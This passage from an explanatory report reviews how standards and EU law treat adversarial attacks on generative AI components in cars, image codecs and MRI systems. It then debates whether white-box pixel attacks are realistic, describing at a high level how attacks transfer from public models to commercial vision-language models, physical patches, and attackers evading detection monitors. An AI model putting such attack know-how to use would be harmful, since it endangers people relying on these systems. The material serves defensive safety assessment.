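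ISO/PAS 8800 is of limited help with generative simulators. It has sections on virtual and physical testing and on confidence in development tools, but ISO states that the document provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. ISO's catalogue has listed it as due for revision since February 2026.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole product is safe. It does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for performance, so a manufacturer following it would have to justify its own choice of attacks and attack budgets for both generative and other components.

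NIST's taxonomy covers adversarial inputs in the most detail, but it is guidance and sets no product requirements. It warns that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, so the evidence for most defences is experimental and they may fail against new attacks. It also covers generative AI, but a generative codec does not fit neatly into either of its two categories, as the first section explained.

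Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024), the clearest legal text on the subject, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. Where appropriate, they must have measures against data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" (adversarial examples or model evasion). The article doesn't distinguish between generative and other models, or specify an attack budget or test method.

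The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that the amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as certain uses in employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

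Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. They are covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI under those laws. Article 15 does apply directly to many medical devices under the Act as adopted in 2024. The maker of an AI system for reconstructing MRI scans may therefore have a more explicit legal duty to consider adversarial examples than the maker of a self-driving car.

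### Are white-box pixel attacks realistic?

Many of the experiments in the previous sections gave the attacker powers that few real attackers would have. The researchers knew every weight, changed each pixel of a digital file and attacked a component that outsiders cannot normally reach. Someone who can alter a frame between the camera and the codec could often replace the whole frame instead. Systems in daily use can also fail without an attacker, because of glare, dirt, unusual objects or slow software. A company with a limited testing budget might therefore prevent more injuries by studying these failures than by studying attacks.

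Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) say in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that attacks requiring full access to a driving model are impractical in real-world use, and that attacks needing many queries are too slow for a moving vehicle. Kovalev and colleagues tested JPEG AI only with white-box attacks, partly because compression can weaken the perturbations that black-box methods produce.

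Keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection when the product resembles a public model or contains parts of one, because attacks can transfer between models. They have transferred between driving VLMs and from public CLIP models to commercial VLMs. Kovalev and colleagues warn that attacks on JPEG AI may also transfer to proprietary versions, and recommend testing before wide distribution.

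Zeng and colleagues report that their own attack also transfers well, and say that an attacker needs to know only that the target contains a Transformer, a common type of neural network. But their method computes gradients through a Transformer, so the attacker needs full access to at least one suitable model, though not the target's weights. The attacker must also alter the digital camera image, which a person standing beside the road cannot do.

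Some physical attacks do not require control of the vehicle's software. NIST cites demonstrations in which researchers used adversarial inputs to make vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes or to make a classifier mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. The evidence for generative components is more limited, because researchers tested the patches and camouflage against driving VLMs only in a simulator, and the codec attacks only on image files.

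The defenders' argument that worst-case testing also covers accidents holds only with a proven bound and only for disturbances within the perturbation budget, as in the MRI debate. Such proofs rarely exist for large models, and fog or dirt can change a camera image by far more than the budget allows. White-box tests are also a poor way to estimate accident rates, because they do not measure how often a failure would happen by chance.

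The objection is strongest for a closed system such as a hospital scanner. It is weaker for a codec that accepts pictures from strangers or a vehicle that passes posters and stickers on the street. It is also weaker when a manufacturer relies on a monitor to detect attacks, because the monitor has to work against people who try to evade it.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the attacker's knowledge and access as one assumption. Knowledge can leak, and an attacker can buy a vehicle and study it, so it is sensible to assume the attacker knows the weights. Access to the input is easier to limit and check. The shuttle assessment therefore assumes that the attacker knows the software fully but can attack it only with a printed panel. If an attack on the codec's internal code succeeds in the laboratory, engineers can use it to find a weakness, then test whether any panel can exploit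 it through the camera.
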